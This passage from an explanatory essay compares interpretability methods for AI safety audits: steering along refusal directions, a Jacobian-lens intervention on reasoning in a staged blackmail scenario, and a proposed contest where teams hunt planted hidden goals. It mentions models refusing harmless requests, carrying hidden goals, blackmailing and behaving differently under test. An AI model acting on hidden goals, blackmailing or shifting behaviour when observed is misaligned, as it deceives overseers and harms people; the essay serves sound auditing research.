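Small changes in a vector can have large effects in later layers, and one direction can serve several purposes. For example, steering with any of the 11 refusal directions also changed how often models refused harmless requests. The side effects can be more serious in the J-space. Removing a few words related to testing left the model able to reason about the blackmail scenario, but removing all the active contents nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning. A shared representation becomes more useful for monitoring as it supports more behaviours,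 but deleting it also becomes riskier.

Side effects matter less in an intervention for an audit than in a permanent change. Anthropic needed to alter Sonnet 4.5 only during a test, to see whether its behaviour changed. A patch in a released model, such as the one for repeated words, has to preserve performance on everything users do with the model, and five benchmarks can't show that it does.

### What a fair comparison would require

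There is too little evidence to say which strategy would improve safety more per year of work. None of these studies reports how many hours the researchers worked, and publication dates are a poor substitute because a quick project may rely on years of earlier research. Arditi and colleagues could calculate their direction in a few steps, but the idea of looking for one came from general work on how models represent concepts. Researchers are also less likely to publish failed attempts to explain a safety problem, whichever strategy they used.

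Most of the tests involved simple refusals, staged scenarios or goals that other researchers had planted. Researchers can check their answer when a goal has been planted, but the training may also make it unusually easy to find. For example, the hidden-goal feature was active in every conversation, whereas a goal that appeared naturally might be active only when it mattered.

Researchers could compare the strategies by giving several teams the same set of models, some with hidden goals and some without. Each team would have the same time and computing power but different tools: conversation only, probes and steering, the Jacobian lens, or attribution graphs. Earlier auditing exercises have asked teams to find a hidden goal. A fuller version would also count false alarms on the models without hidden goals, and ask each team to remove the harmful behaviour and predict what else would change.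 Work on general mechanisms would also need credit for the tools it had made possible, but a contest lasting a few weeks can't measure that contribution.
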